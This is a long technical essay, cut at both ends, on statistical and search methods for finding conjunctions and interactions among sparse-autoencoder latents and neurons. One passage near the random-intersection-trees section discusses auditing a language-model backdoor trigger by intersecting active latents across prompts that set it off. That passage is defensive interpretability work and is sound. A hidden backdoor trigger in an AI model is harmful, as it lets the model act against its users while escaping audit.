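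where n is the number of tokens in a group and s² the variance within it, which for a firing rate is m(1 − m). The contrast is 0.55 for the narrow unit, with a standard error of 0.035, and 0.37 for the broad unit, with a standard error of 0.033. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 joint tokens.

A regression gives the same number. In the model

unit = β₀ + β₁·star + β₂·coffee + β₃·star·coffee,

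with both features coded 0 or 1, the coefficient β₃ of the product term equals the contrast, as VanderWeele and Knol show. In a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of firing, the product term is the same contrast computed on log-odds. If the regression uses continuous feature strengths instead, the product term can also pick up curvature in the effect of one feature, because the product of two correlated strengths resembles the square of either. Adding squared terms guards against this.

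In a log-linear model, the logarithm of the expected count for each combination of on/off states is a sum of terms for single variables, pairs and larger sets. *Uncovering hidden network architecture from spiking activities* uses this model for two neurons, and the pair term measures how strongly they fire together. With "star", "coffee" and the candidate as variables, there are eight counts and a three-way term. Without the three-way term, the odds ratio between "star" and the candidate must be the same whether or not "coffee" is present. The likelihood-ratio test compares the fit of the models with and without the three-way term, and a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

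| Test | Narrow unit | Broad unit | What rejection establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, or product term in a linear regression | 0.55 (standard error 0.035) | 0.37 (0.033) | The effects on the firing rate do not add |
| Product term in a logistic regression | 1.56 (0.29) | −0.02 (0.20) | The effects on the log-odds do not add |
| Likelihood-ratio test of the three-way term | 32.0 | 0.01 | The odds ratio between "star" and the unit depends on "coffee" |

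The last two tests agree because they examine the same quantity. The broad unit has a large interaction in its firing rate but none in log-odds, which is another case of scale dependence.

None of these tests shows that a unit fires only when both features are present. The broad unit's contrast is 11 standard errors from zero, yet the unit fires on a fifth of the tokens with "star" alone. Even the narrow unit fires ten times as often with "star" alone as with neither feature. To show that a unit fires only on the conjunction, one must also check that its rates in the other three groups are low, preferably against a threshold chosen in advance. For the narrow unit, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limits are about 2.6 per cent for "star" alone and 4 per cent for "coffee" alone, so it would pass a threshold of 5 per cent but fail one of 1 per cent. If a unit never fires in n tokens,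 the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 tokens without a firing to show that a rate is below 0.1 per cent.

The log-linear test can miss a perfect AND. Suppose a unit fires on 120 of the 200 joint tokens and on none of the other 99,800. A logistic model with no product term can fit this as closely as one likes, by giving each feature a huge positive effect and the constant an even larger negative value. The likelihood-ratio statistic is then zero, because an AND can be a plain sum followed by a threshold. *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models* (2011) explains that when empty cells leave such a model without a finite best fit, standard errors are no longer well defined and the number of degrees of freedom becomes meaningless. Adding half a count to every cell, a common fix, gives a three-way term of 4.1 with a standard error of 2.5, which is not significant.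 The contrast in firing rates does detect the AND, with a value of 0.60, about 17 standard errors from zero.

### Too few joint occurrences

Rare features make the joint group very small. Suppose "star" and "coffee" are independent and each is active on one token in a thousand. In 100 million tokens, each is active about 100,000 times, but they are active together only about 100 times. If a third feature is equally rare and independent, the expected number of tokens with all three is 0.1, so the sample has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Collecting 100 examples of the triple would take about 100 billion tokens.

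One hundred joint tokens are enough to detect a strong pair unit. If it fires on half of them and almost never elsewhere, its contrast is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05. With that standard error, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect a contrast of 0.14 or more (about 2.8 standard errors) at least four times out of five. The average firing rate on the 100,000 "star" tokens has a standard error of at most 0.0016, about thirty times smaller. According to UC Davis teaching notes on interaction, a contrast needs enough data in all four groups and is usually less precise than a main effect. A larger sample of ordinary text helps only by adding joint tokens.

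For rare outcomes, VanderWeele and Knol describe the case-only estimator, which here would use only the tokens on which the unit fires. If the two features are independent in the text as a whole, the odds ratio between them among those tokens equals their interaction on the ratio scale, m₁₁m₀₀/(m₁₀m₀₁). Researchers who judge a latent by the texts that activate it most rely on the same kind of data.

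The case-only estimate can be far off when the features are not independent. In the table above, it is 19.4 for the narrow unit and 3.1 for the broad one. But "star" and "coffee" are associated across the whole sample, with an odds ratio of 9.7, and dividing by this gives the correct values, 2.0 and 0.32. For the broad unit, even the direction of the estimate is wrong, because a ratio below 1 means that the joint rate is lower than the separate rate ratios predict. Finding both features in most of a latent's top examples is therefore weak evidence of a conjunction unless one also knows how often they occur together elsewhere.

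### Text chosen or written for the test

Choosing tokens by the state of the two features avoids much of this waste. With 500 tokens in each of the four groups, the standard error is at most 0.045, slightly lower than with the 100 million random tokens in the example above. The selection does not bias the four rates as long as it doesn't depend on whether the candidate fired. Finding 500 tokens where both features are active still requires searching about 500 million tokens if such tokens occur once in a million.

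Writing sentences for the purpose is quicker, and it can separate features that never occur apart in ordinary text. But a sentence written to contain both a star and coffee may be odd in other ways, and the candidate may respond to those. Bolik and colleagues found that even adding an adjective can switch off many of a noun's latents. Sentences made from a template also share most of their wording, so 500 sentences from five templates may carry little more information than five independent ones. A written test set also can't be used to estimate how often the conjunction occurs in normal use. It makes sense to use written sentences to rule out candidates, then check the remaining ones on whatever natural joint tokens exist.

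Bolik and colleagues also used inputs that contain no text. Each feature in their toy model has a known activation vector, so they represented two features together by adding their vectors. They passed the sum through the SAE's encoder and compared the active latents with the expected ones, which are those active for either feature alone. Recall is the share of expected latents that are active for the sum, and precision is the share of latents active for the sum that were expected.

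A similar check could expose a latent that an SAE created by merging two features. One would add the directions of "star" and "coffee" to an ordinary activation and see whether the candidate latent fires. If it does, its firing is not evidence that the network combined the features, because the input contained only their sum. If it doesn't fire, the result is harder to interpret, because the sum may differ from any activation the network produces on real text.

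### Other explanations for a large contrast

A correlated third feature can produce the whole pattern. Suppose a latent responds only to names of coffee-shop companies, and these names occur on 60 per cent of the joint tokens, 2 per cent of the "star" tokens, 3 per cent of the "coffee" tokens and 0.2 per cent of the rest. The latent then has exactly the same rates as the narrow unit. Splitting the table by the third feature reveals this, because the latent fires on tokens with a company name regardless of "star" and "coffee". This check works only for features that have been measured. VanderWeele and Knol note that some unmeasured confounders leave an interaction unbiased, for instance when the two exposures are independent and the confounder affects only one of them and does not interact with the other. Company names don't meet these conditions because they are associated with both features.

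The threshold for calling a feature "active" also affects the table. Suppose "star" is weakly present, below the threshold, on 5 per cent of the tokens in the "coffee only" group. If the narrow unit fires on 60 per cent of those tokens, they account for its entire 3 per cent firing rate in that group. A lower threshold would fix this, but it would also count interference as a feature, which dilutes the joint group. Some SAEs apply their limit on active latents to a whole batch, so whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. To avoid this, Levinson used 5 million tokens to choose a fixed threshold for each latent that matched its usual firing rate. Repeating the test at several thresholds shows how much the result depends on the choice.

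Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the standard errors above may be far too small. If the 200 joint tokens come from ten documents with twenty each, and the candidate's firings on any two tokens of a document have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times larger. The 200 tokens are then equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the narrow unit's contrast is about 5 standard errors above zero instead of about 16. A simple remedy is to estimate the standard error by resampling whole documents instead of tokens, although ten documents are too few for this to be reliable.

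The hardest problem is that the "star" and "coffee" latents may not match the network's features. If an SAE has split "coffee" into one latent for the drink and another for cafés, a test that uses only the drink latent will put some joint tokens in the "star only" group, and the candidate will seem to fire on "star" alone. If the SAE has merged "star" and "coffee" into one latent, and the separate latents don't fire when both features are present, the test will put the joint tokens in the "neither" group, and the candidate will seem to fire when neither feature is present.

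*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) fits a log-linear model with single and pair terms to the on/off states of latents. Latents that divide one concept into separate regions have strongly negative pair terms because they rarely fire together. A merged latent and the latents for its parts should show the same pattern, so strongly negative pair terms are a possible warning sign of merging. The model has no three-way terms and therefore cannot represent how a third latent depends on the conjunction of two others.

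The dictionary may also lack a constituent altogether. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. Some latents in each had no counterpart in the others, and the latents that fired least often were the least likely to be shared. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), the training method no longer recovers all the features once co-occurrence exceeds a critical level. Rare features give too few joint tokens and unreliable latents, while features that often occur together give plenty of joint tokens but are harder to learn separately. Running the test with a second dictionary, or with labels taken from the text itself, partly guards against these problems.

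### Null distributions that keep the main effects

Shuffling can replace the textbook standard error, but shuffling the candidate's firings across all tokens destroys the main effects along with any interaction. A significant result then shows only that the candidate is related to at least one of the features.

Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, used this kind of shuffling to estimate false positive rates, with 500 shuffles of the target per data set. They trained networks with a probability distribution over their weights on three data sets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, and measured interactions from second derivatives. When they averaged the absolute values of the derivatives, every pair of variables in the housing data appeared to interact. Averaging first and then taking the absolute value gave a false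 positive rate of 1.5 per cent there, but this score misses interactions whose sign varies. A compromise that averaged within clusters of similar inputs had rates of 4 to 10 per cent across the three data sets. Because no variable predicts a shuffled target, these rates do not show how often a strong main effect is mistaken for an interaction.

All three researchers addressed this in later work with other colleagues. In *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning*, Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2022) point out that a neural network mixes main effects and interactions in its internal representations, so a network trained without main effects learns different representations. In simulated data with ten genes and six true interactions, most of the false interactions looked significant when they shuffled the target, and also when they shuffled only the residuals from a model without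 interactions. They then fitted a network with main effects only, shuffled its residuals, added them back to the predicted main effects and trained a new network on the result. Testing against this null distribution correctly rejected false interactions. *AprioriGWAS, a New Pattern Mining Strategy for Detecting Genetic Variants* also describes both ordinary permutation and traditional conditional permutation as invalid for testing gene–gene interactions.

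For a unit that either fires or does not, adding a shuffled residual to a predicted rate gives impossible values, but one can simulate new firings instead. *Assessing interactions between the associations of common genetic susceptibility variants, reproductive history*, a study of breast cancer, fitted a logistic model with main effects only, used it to predict each person's probability of being a case, and drew 10,000 sets of artificial cases from those probabilities. In neuroscience, *State-Space Analysis of Time-Varying Higher-Order Spike Correlation* takes a related approach to recorded spikes by comparing the evidence for a three-way interaction with its distribution in 1,000 surrogate data sets.

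The logistic null changes the conclusions of the worked example. For the narrow unit, a model with only main effects predicts firing on 49 per cent of the joint tokens and a contrast of 0.41, so the observed 0.55 should be compared with 0.41, not with zero. For the broad unit, the model predicts a contrast of 0.37, the same as the observed value. Any such null must also preserve the dependence between tokens in the same document, for example by simulating a shared effect for each document.

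### From recordings to the effects of an intervention

Even if a candidate passes all these checks, its recorded association with the two features does not determine what would happen if someone removed one of those features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general result of this kind for scores researchers use to choose SAE latents, including correlations, differences between group averages and linear probe coefficients.

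The proof is easiest to follow with two prompts. Let x₁ and x₂ be their activations, let F be the function that turns an activation into the output, and let v be a direction of length 1 perpendicular to x₁ − x₂. Now define

Fₜ(x) = F(x) + t·v·(x − x₁),

where t is any number and v·(x − x₁) measures how far x has moved from x₁ along v. The added term is zero at both x₁ and x₂, so Fₜ gives the same outputs as F on both prompts, and every score computed from these recordings is the same. But if we move an activation a distance ε along v, the added term changes the output by εt. Since t can be any number, the recordings are compatible with any effect, positive or negative.

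Adding prompts reduces the number of unobserved directions but may not eliminate them. Guo and colleagues analysed their prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the activations in each group varied in at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions. This argument would no longer apply if activations varied in every direction, as they might in a very large sample. Even then, a score based on one latent could mislead. Guo and colleagues give an example in which two coordinates always have the same value but only the second affects the output. A probe on the first predicts a strong effect, but changing the first doesn't change the output.

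When a network's weights are available, gradients supply the missing information by measuring how the output responds to a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues tested this by ablating single latents in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of that effect 91 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a linear probe.

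The probe's figures are worse than chance partly because of how the comparison works. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero change for any latent that is inactive there, and the comparison counts a zero as a disagreement. Averaging over token positions removed almost all of these zeros. However, the averaged probes still had the opposite sign to the gradient-based estimate in 16 to 54 per cent of cases, and they typically overstated the size of the effect several-fold. Observation and intervention therefore do give different results, but the 17 to 35 per cent figures exaggerate how often a sensible probe gets the sign wrong.

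The same construction extends to conjunctions. Take two perpendicular directions v and w in which the recorded activations do not vary, and add the product

t·[v·(x − x₁)]·[w·(x − x₁)]

to F. This term is zero on every recorded activation. It is also zero after moving from any of them along v alone or w alone, but moving a distance ε along both changes the output by tε². Two networks could thus agree on all the recordings and on the effect of each separate edit, and still differ by any amount in the joint effect.

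Even the gradients at the recorded activations are identical in this example, so the remedy that works for single latents is not enough for pairs. Gradient predictions for separate latents always add, so they contain no interaction. When both features of the AND gate ReLU(a + b − 1) are on, each has a gradient of 1, so the predicted drop from removing both is 2, but the actual drop is 1. A gradient can help detect the interaction if one computes it twice, with "coffee" present and with "coffee" ablated, and checks whether the effect of "star" changes.

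Recordings can therefore identify candidates, but showing that a unit depends on both features requires ablating them. This takes a lot of compute for millions of candidates but little for one. The narrow unit would need 600 further runs, three for each of the 200 joint tokens. If the unit actually detects company names, it will keep firing when "star" and "coffee" are ablated.

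## Searching for the combinations worth testing

Testing one candidate combination takes little compute, but it has to be chosen from a very long list. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs and 7.3 × 10¹¹ triples. If 64 latents are active on each token, they form only 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples per token. A million tokens therefore contain about 2 billion occurrences of pairs, an average of 15 for each possible pair. They contain about 42 billion occurrences of triples, so at least 94 per cent of possible triples never occur in the sample. Counting every pair is feasible, and Levinson did so for a slightly larger dictionary. For combinations of three or more latents, a search has to skip most of the candidates.

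Comparing two prompts is one way to reduce the number of pairs to test. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, only latents whose activation differs between a clean and a corrupted prompt can receive a score. That leaves about 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 latents per example and cuts the number of pairs from 91 billion to between 57 and 484 million. But the comparison also drops any constituent that is equally active on both prompts, such as "is a political leader" when comparing Merkel and Biden.

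### When part of a set reveals the rest

A greedy search builds a set one feature at a time. It keeps the features that best predict the target (the unit or behaviour to explain), then tries adding others to them. This works only if an incomplete set already partly predicts the target.

Such a search can fail completely when the target is the parity of three independent features, each on half the time. Whatever the states of any two features, the third determines the target, so no single feature or pair carries any information about it. Only a test of all three features together can find the interaction.

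An AND does leave a trace in its parts. If two independent features are each on with probability p, their AND has a covariance of p²(1 − p) with each of them. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of √(p/(1 + p)), which is only about 0.1 at p = 0.01. The same calculation for other targets gives these correlations with a single constituent:

| Target | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
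|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| AND of three | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Parity of two (XOR) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Parity of three | 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

ANDs are therefore hard to find in ordinary text, and parities are hard to find in ablation runs that keep each feature half the time. Most features are rare in ordinary text, so an AND barely correlates with its constituents, while a parity is almost the same as an OR and correlates strongly with each feature. In the ablation runs, an AND has clear effects that can be detected from smaller subsets of its features, but a parity has none.

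A correlation of 0.1 is easy to detect in a million tokens, but a greedy search that keeps only the few most correlated features can still discard both "star" and "coffee" before trying them together, because latents for related topics may correlate more strongly with the target.

Some sets of features are informative even though no single feature in them is. Shah and Meinshausen (2013), in *Random Intersection Trees*, give an example with two features and two classes of observations. Each feature is equally common in both classes, but the features are independent in one class and always on or off together in the other. If each is on 1 per cent of the time, both are on in 0.01 per cent of the first class and 1 per cent of the second. A search that starts with single features would have no basis for keeping either.

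Screening pairs for the interaction itself avoids the greedy step. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) scores pairs after adjusting for the main effects of their two members, and aims to use less computation than a full check of every pair. *SCAN* (2026) trains an additive network that selects its higher-order terms by gradient descent instead of listing them all. But gradient descent, like the greedy step, needs partial progress to follow, so a balanced parity is likely to be hard for it too.

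Pairwise measurements can sometimes help identify a larger set of interacting features. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) adds features in random order and compares each feature's contribution when it comes before or after another. In a three-way AND, only the last feature added changes the output. The earlier feature in each pair therefore contributes nothing, and this shared pattern suggests that the three features interact as a group. Unlike a search of recorded activations, the method requires a new run for every addition.

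### Starting from the tokens where the target fires

The correlation between an AND and its constituents is low because "star" usually appears without "coffee", and the AND then stays off. But whenever an exact AND fires, all its constituents are present. One can therefore find candidate constituents by taking a few tokens on which the AND fires and keeping only the latents active on all of them.

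Suppose the target is the AND of two latents, and 64 of 16,384 latents are active on each token. On the first token, 62 unrelated latents are active alongside the pair. If these activate independently, each has a 62 in 16,382 chance of also being active on the second token, so about 0.23 remain on average. A third token reduces this to 0.0009. An AND of three or five latents needs no more tokens than a pair, whereas the number of candidates in a brute-force search grows enormously with the number of latents in the AND.

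Real latents are not independent, and some are active on a large share of tokens. The table shows how well two kinds of unwanted latent survive.

| Tokens intersected | Unrelated latents left, on average | Chance of keeping a latent active on half of all tokens | Chance of keeping a latent active on 90% of the target's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 25% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 12.5% | 73% |
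| 10 | almost 0 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 30 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

If "coffee" always comes with a latent for hot drinks, adding more tokens will not remove the extra latent from the intersection. The intersection will contain "star", "coffee" and "hot drinks", and we cannot tell from the target's tokens which of them matter. To find out, we need tokens with "star" and "coffee" but without "hot drinks", or an ablation.

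Removing frequently active ("dense") latents before the search would help, but it could also remove real constituents of a conjunction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) reports that many dense latents reflect meaningful parts of the model's computation, such as a token's position or part of speech. A conjunction of "coffee" with a position in the text, for example, would lose one of its two conditions. It would be safer to leave dense latents out of the search, then test each one as an additional condition on the sets the search finds.

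Few targets match a conjunction exactly. The narrow unit in the earlier example fired on 384 tokens, of which 120 contained both "star" and "coffee". An intersection of three of its tokens keeps the pair only if all three come from those 120, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of finding the pair therefore requires about 100 random intersections. The broad unit fired on 2,746 tokens, of which only 160 contained both words, so the same chance requires about 15,000 intersections.

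The constituents must also be on the lists, and they will not be if an SAE has merged "star" and "coffee" into a single latent for the pair. It may be possible to avoid this by taking the constituents from an earlier layer's dictionary or by using latents' scores from before the sparsity cut-off. Those scores often stayed positive for the letter latents that Zhang and colleagues studied.

The two halves of a backdoor trigger may sit on different words, so no single token has both. An auditor can instead list every latent active anywhere in each prompt and intersect the lists. A prompt of 100 tokens can activate up to 6,400 latents, or 39 per cent of the dictionary, so it takes about 12 prompts rather than three to reduce the expected number of unrelated latents to 0.2. This is still practical, but the auditor must already have a dozen prompts that set off the backdoor. Intersection can therefore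 help explain an observed behaviour, but it cannot find one that no test has triggered.

### Random intersection trees

Shah and Meinshausen developed a search algorithm based on repeated intersection. It takes observations from two classes, where each observation lists its active variables. Here the classes would be the tokens on which the target fires and all other tokens. The algorithm searches for sets of variables that are common in the target class (frequency at least θ₁) and rare in the other (frequency at most θ₀).

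Each tree starts with the list of variables active in one random observation from the target class. Each branch keeps only the variables that are also active in another random observation from that class, and further branches repeat this on the shortened list. Branches share their earlier intersections, which saves computation because the lists are longest at the start. The sets left at the ends of the branches are the candidates, and running many trees makes it likely that they include a combination common in the class.

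A branch can stop early once its set is too common in the other class, because further intersections can only shrink the set and a smaller set is at least as common. To estimate these frequencies quickly, Shah and Meinshausen shuffle the observations many times and record the first one in which each variable is active. Variables that often share the same first observation tend to occur together. They suggest 100 shuffles for frequencies of 1 per cent or more. This resolution is coarse for SAE latents, since two independent latents that are each active on one token in 256 occur together on only one in about 65,000. The check would therefore stop only branches whose sets consist of very common latents.

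The cost depends on how common the set is compared with the variables. If the variables outside the set are independent of it, the number of operations for p variables grows no faster than roughly p^τ, where

τ = log θ₁ ÷ log δ.

Here θ₁ is the set's frequency in the target class and δ is the most common variable's frequency there. For the narrow unit, the pair is active on 31 per cent of the target's tokens. If no latent is more common there than "star", at 42 per cent, τ is about 1.3, compared with 2 for checking every pair. One independent latent active on 90 per cent of the target's tokens would raise τ to about 11. This is only an upper bound, but it is another reason to set dense latents aside first.

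Shah and Meinshausen tested the algorithm on finished games of noughts and crosses, where a win depends on three squares and any one square is a weak predictor of the winner. They added 100 irrelevant variables and did not specify that winning lines have three squares. All 16 winning lines (eight for each player) were among the 40 sets the algorithm found most often. With 400 irrelevant variables, a simple classifier built from its sets still made no errors, but the error rate of random forests, which average many decision trees, had risen sharply. In a second test, on news articles, the algorithm searched for combinations of words that identify a topic. For 46 of 52 topics, its combinations were more accurate on new articles than those from a sparse linear model.

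Neither test requires the members of a set to interact. Two words that each raise the odds of a topic independently can form a set that is common in that topic and rare elsewhere. The output is therefore a list of candidates for the four-state comparison. The algorithm also misses conditions that depend on a feature being absent. For a unit that responds to "coffee" without "tea", it would return only "coffee". It cannot return the pair for an XOR, because each token that satisfies an XOR contains only one of the two features.

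The lists record only whether a variable is active, and *The xyz algorithm for fast interaction search in high-dimensional data* (2016) notes that it is unclear how to extend the method to continuous data. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017) offer one way to do this in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*. They train a random forest, make its most useful variables more likely to be selected in the next forest, and repeat. They then intersect the lists of variables that the last forest used to classify different observations. To measure stability, they rerun the procedure on resampled data and record how often each set of variables reappears.

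In simulations, this method recovered rules with up to eight variables in many settings where an ordinary random forest rarely led to sets of more than two. In fruit-fly embryos, it used the proteins bound to DNA sequences to predict which sequences switch genes on. Of the 20 protein pairs that appeared in more than half of the reruns, 80 per cent were already known to interact physically. One stable triple behaved like an AND, with up to 60 per cent of sequences active when all three proteins were plentiful but fewer than 10 per cent when the first was scarce. However, the forests choose their variables greedily, so this method, unlike the original algorithm, could lose a conjunction of rare latents before the intersection step.

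### Pruning by frequency

Retailers face a similar search problem when they look for products that customers buy together. *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994) presents the Apriori algorithm, which relies on the fact that a set cannot occur more often than any of its subsets. The algorithm counts single items, discards those below a minimum count, and combines the rest into pairs. It then counts and filters the pairs in the same way, and continues with larger sets. In one of the paper's examples, the frequent triples are 123, 124, 134, 135 and 234. Joining them produces the candidates 1234 and 1345, but the algorithm drops 1345 without counting it because 145 is not a frequent triple.

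This method finds common combinations rather than interactions when it is applied to all tokens. In a million tokens, a latent with average frequency is active about 3,900 times, and two such latents that are independent are active together about 15 times. A minimum count of 100 would remove most pairs that co-occur by chance, but also any real conjunction that occurs less often.

Applying it only to the target's tokens works better. Among the narrow unit's 384 tokens, an unrelated latent of average frequency appears once or twice, while "star" appears 160 times, "coffee" appears 150 times, and the two appear together 120 times. With a minimum count of 96, the first pass would remove almost every unrelated latent. Shah and Meinshausen object that such pruning has no general advantage over brute force when no single variable is informative. That is a serious problem for variables that are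 often on, but less so for sparse latents, because most of them are too rare to survive the first pass.

Correlated latents cause a different problem. If 20 latents are always active together, they have more than one million frequent subsets, and Apriori counts them all. An intersection returns the group of 20 directly. Another algorithm, Eclat, lists the observations that contain each item and intersects these lists. *Probabilistic and reinforced mining of association rules* (2025) reports that Eclat is often faster than Apriori on sparse data, but Eclat looks for the same frequent sets, so it misses the same rare ones.

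### Searching through the weights

A network's weights may show which input features can interact, even if those features never occur together in the sample. In 2017, Tsang and colleagues built a search on the fact that features can interact only if their paths through the network meet at a hidden unit. If the paths meet only at the final sum, the features' effects are added together.

Their method starts by training a network on the data, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. For each unit in the first hidden layer, the strength of a set I is

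z × min |wᵢ|, over the features i in I,

where wᵢ is the weight from feature i to the unit. The factor z multiplies the absolute weights along every path from the unit to the output and adds up the results, which gives an upper limit on how strongly the unit can affect the output. The minimum ensures that a set scores zero if any of its members has no connection to the unit. For example, if z is 2 and the weights are 0.9 for "star", 0.8 for "coffee" and 0.1 for company names, the pair "star" and "coffee" scores 1.6 and the triple scores 0.2.

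To avoid scoring every set, the method sorts each unit's inputs by absolute weight and considers only the top two, the top three and so on. It then adds up each set's scores across units. With 16,384 inputs and 140 units, there are at most 2.3 million candidate sets of all sizes. Finally, the method adds the highest-ranked sets to an additive model one at a time until the model's predictions stop improving.

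Tsang and colleagues tested the method on ten known functions of ten variables. They scored how well it ranked interacting pairs above others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the much slower method of Sorokina and colleagues. Strong main effects could produce false interactions, so one version of the network had a separate part for each variable. This raised the score from 0.85 to nearly 1 on one function, but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70 on another, where the separate parts absorbed some of a real interaction.

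Like the crosscoder score, this score leaves out the unit's bias, so it cannot distinguish an AND gate from a unit that only adds two features. The method also assumes that interactions form in the first hidden layer and that each involves the largest weights of some unit. Newgas's networks for universal AND violate the second assumption. Every neuron helped to compute every pair, and its weights took only two values, so sorting them gives no information about individual pairs. The method also works poorly on overlapping pairs, as in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which has no three-way interaction.

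*Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the product of weights with a measure from topology. The method starts with no connections and adds them from strongest to weakest. A set's "birth" is the weight threshold at which connections first link all its features, and no others, to the output. Its "death" is the threshold at which another feature joins. The set's strength is the difference between the two. If "star", "coffee" and the output connect to a unit with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and company names connect to it with a weight of 0.2, the pair has a birth of 0.7, a death of 0.2 and a strength of 0.5.

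Liu and colleagues prove that small changes in the weights produce only small changes in the strength of any set found both before and after the change, so a few more steps of training should not reorder the candidates. The new measure was only slightly better than the older one on the same ten functions, averaging 0.957 against 0.951. The new measure also leaves out the biases, and at each unit it can produce only nested sets, each containing the one before. So if "coffee" has a larger weight than company names at a unit, that unit never yields the pair of "star" and company names.

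Both methods analyse a network that takes the features as its inputs, whereas a language model takes tokens. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, get around this by training a small network to imitate the model near one input. They switch off random subsets of that input's features, record the model's output about 5,000 times, train the small network on the results and search its weights for interactions. They repeat this for 1,000 inputs and rank interactions by how often they recur. On advertising data with about 40 features, this took less than an hour. Ranking by recurrence helps remove accidental findings, but a conjunction that matters on only one input in a thousand would rank near the bottom.

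### Logical formulas for a neuron

A search can also produce a formula that mixes AND, OR and NOT. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) built such formulas from a fixed list of labelled concepts. They treated a neuron as on or off at each location in an image, and scored how well a formula matched the neuron by intersection over union (IoU), the number of locations where both are on divided by the number where at least one is on.

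Mu and Andreas used a beam search that starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each one with every other concept, and keeps the ten best formulas for the next round. For 512 neurons in a network that recognises scenes, allowing up to ten concepts instead of one raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", but the longer formula showed that it responded to many kinds of sports field. They judged that 69 per cent of a sample of 128 neurons had learned a meaningful combination, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Even the longer formulas matched the neurons poorly, since an average IoU of 0.099 means that neuron and formula overlapped on only about a tenth of the locations where either was on.

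Like other greedy methods, beam search can discard concepts that score poorly alone but well together. If "star" and "coffee" are independent and each is on 1 per cent of the time, each has an IoU of 0.01 with their AND, while the complete formula has an IoU of 1. Ten related concepts with slightly higher scores are enough to push both out of the beam.

In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) measured how often beam search misses the best formula. With 1,198 concepts and three connectives (AND, OR and AND NOT), there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, counting different orders separately. Their algorithm calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach. It discards the partial formula if that limit is below a score that another formula is certain to achieve, so it never discards the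 best formula.

To compute the bounds, the algorithm separates locations with exactly one concept from those with several. Joining two concepts with AND removes every location with only one, so the algorithm can calculate that part of the score exactly and estimate only the rest. For a ResNet, an image-recognition network, the search took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as the original beam search. A beam search guided by similar estimates took about two minutes but had no guarantee.

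When concepts overlapped, beam search missed the optimal formula for 9 per cent of neurons in the ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet. Most failures involved different concepts, often joined by AND or AND NOT, so conjunctions were among the formulas beam search was most likely to miss. The losses were small, though. In the ResNet, using the optimal formulas raised the average IoU of the affected neurons only from 0.073 to 0.077.

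In 27 per cent of the failures in DenseNet, beam search found a formula with the same IoU as the optimal one but a different structure. Excluding these cases, it missed a higher score for about 28 per cent of all neurons. In one such tie, beam search found "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", while the optimal search found "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". No image contained a ball pit in a dining room, so the two formulas fit the data equally well. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because it implies nothing about a combination that never occurs.

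The guarantee covers only formulas of limited length that use the listed concepts and add them one at a time. If the list lacks "coffee", the best formula will use other concepts to describe the neuron. A high IoU, like any match in recorded activations, does not show how the network computes the neuron's value.

Using SAE latents as the concepts would remove the need for labels but make the optimal search much harder. A dictionary of 16,384 latents allows about 40 trillion formulas of up to three latents. La Rosa and Gilpin also warn that their algorithm slows down when few locations have exactly one concept, as in text, and with 64 latents active on every token, no location would have exactly one.

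## Recovering sparse interactions from masked inputs

If only a few interactions are large, a method from signal processing can find them without testing candidate sets one by one. Each run masks some of the features. The output is always a sum of the same unknown interaction coefficients, but their signs depend on which features are masked, so every run gives information about all of them. When most coefficients are close to zero, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible runs for n features can be enough to recover the large ones.

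Kang and colleagues built SPEX on this principle. SPEX estimates Fourier coefficients, which are the weights of the parity terms. The features are usually the words or sentences of a prompt, but they can be anything an experimenter can switch on and off.

### SPEX by hand

Suppose a prompt has ten features. Keeping both "star" and "coffee" adds 4 to the score for "Seattle", keeping the company feature adds 6, and the other seven features do nothing. Written with parities, the score is

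4 − P(star) − P(coffee) − 3P(company) + P(star, coffee),

where P is +1 if an even number of the features in brackets are on and −1 otherwise. The experimenter doesn't know this formula and wants to recover it without running all 1,024 masks.

SPEX uses small designs in which features switch on and off in fixed patterns. Here are two designs with four masks each. The other seven features also follow patterns, but these patterns do not affect the scores.

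| Run | First design keeps | Score | Second design keeps | Score |
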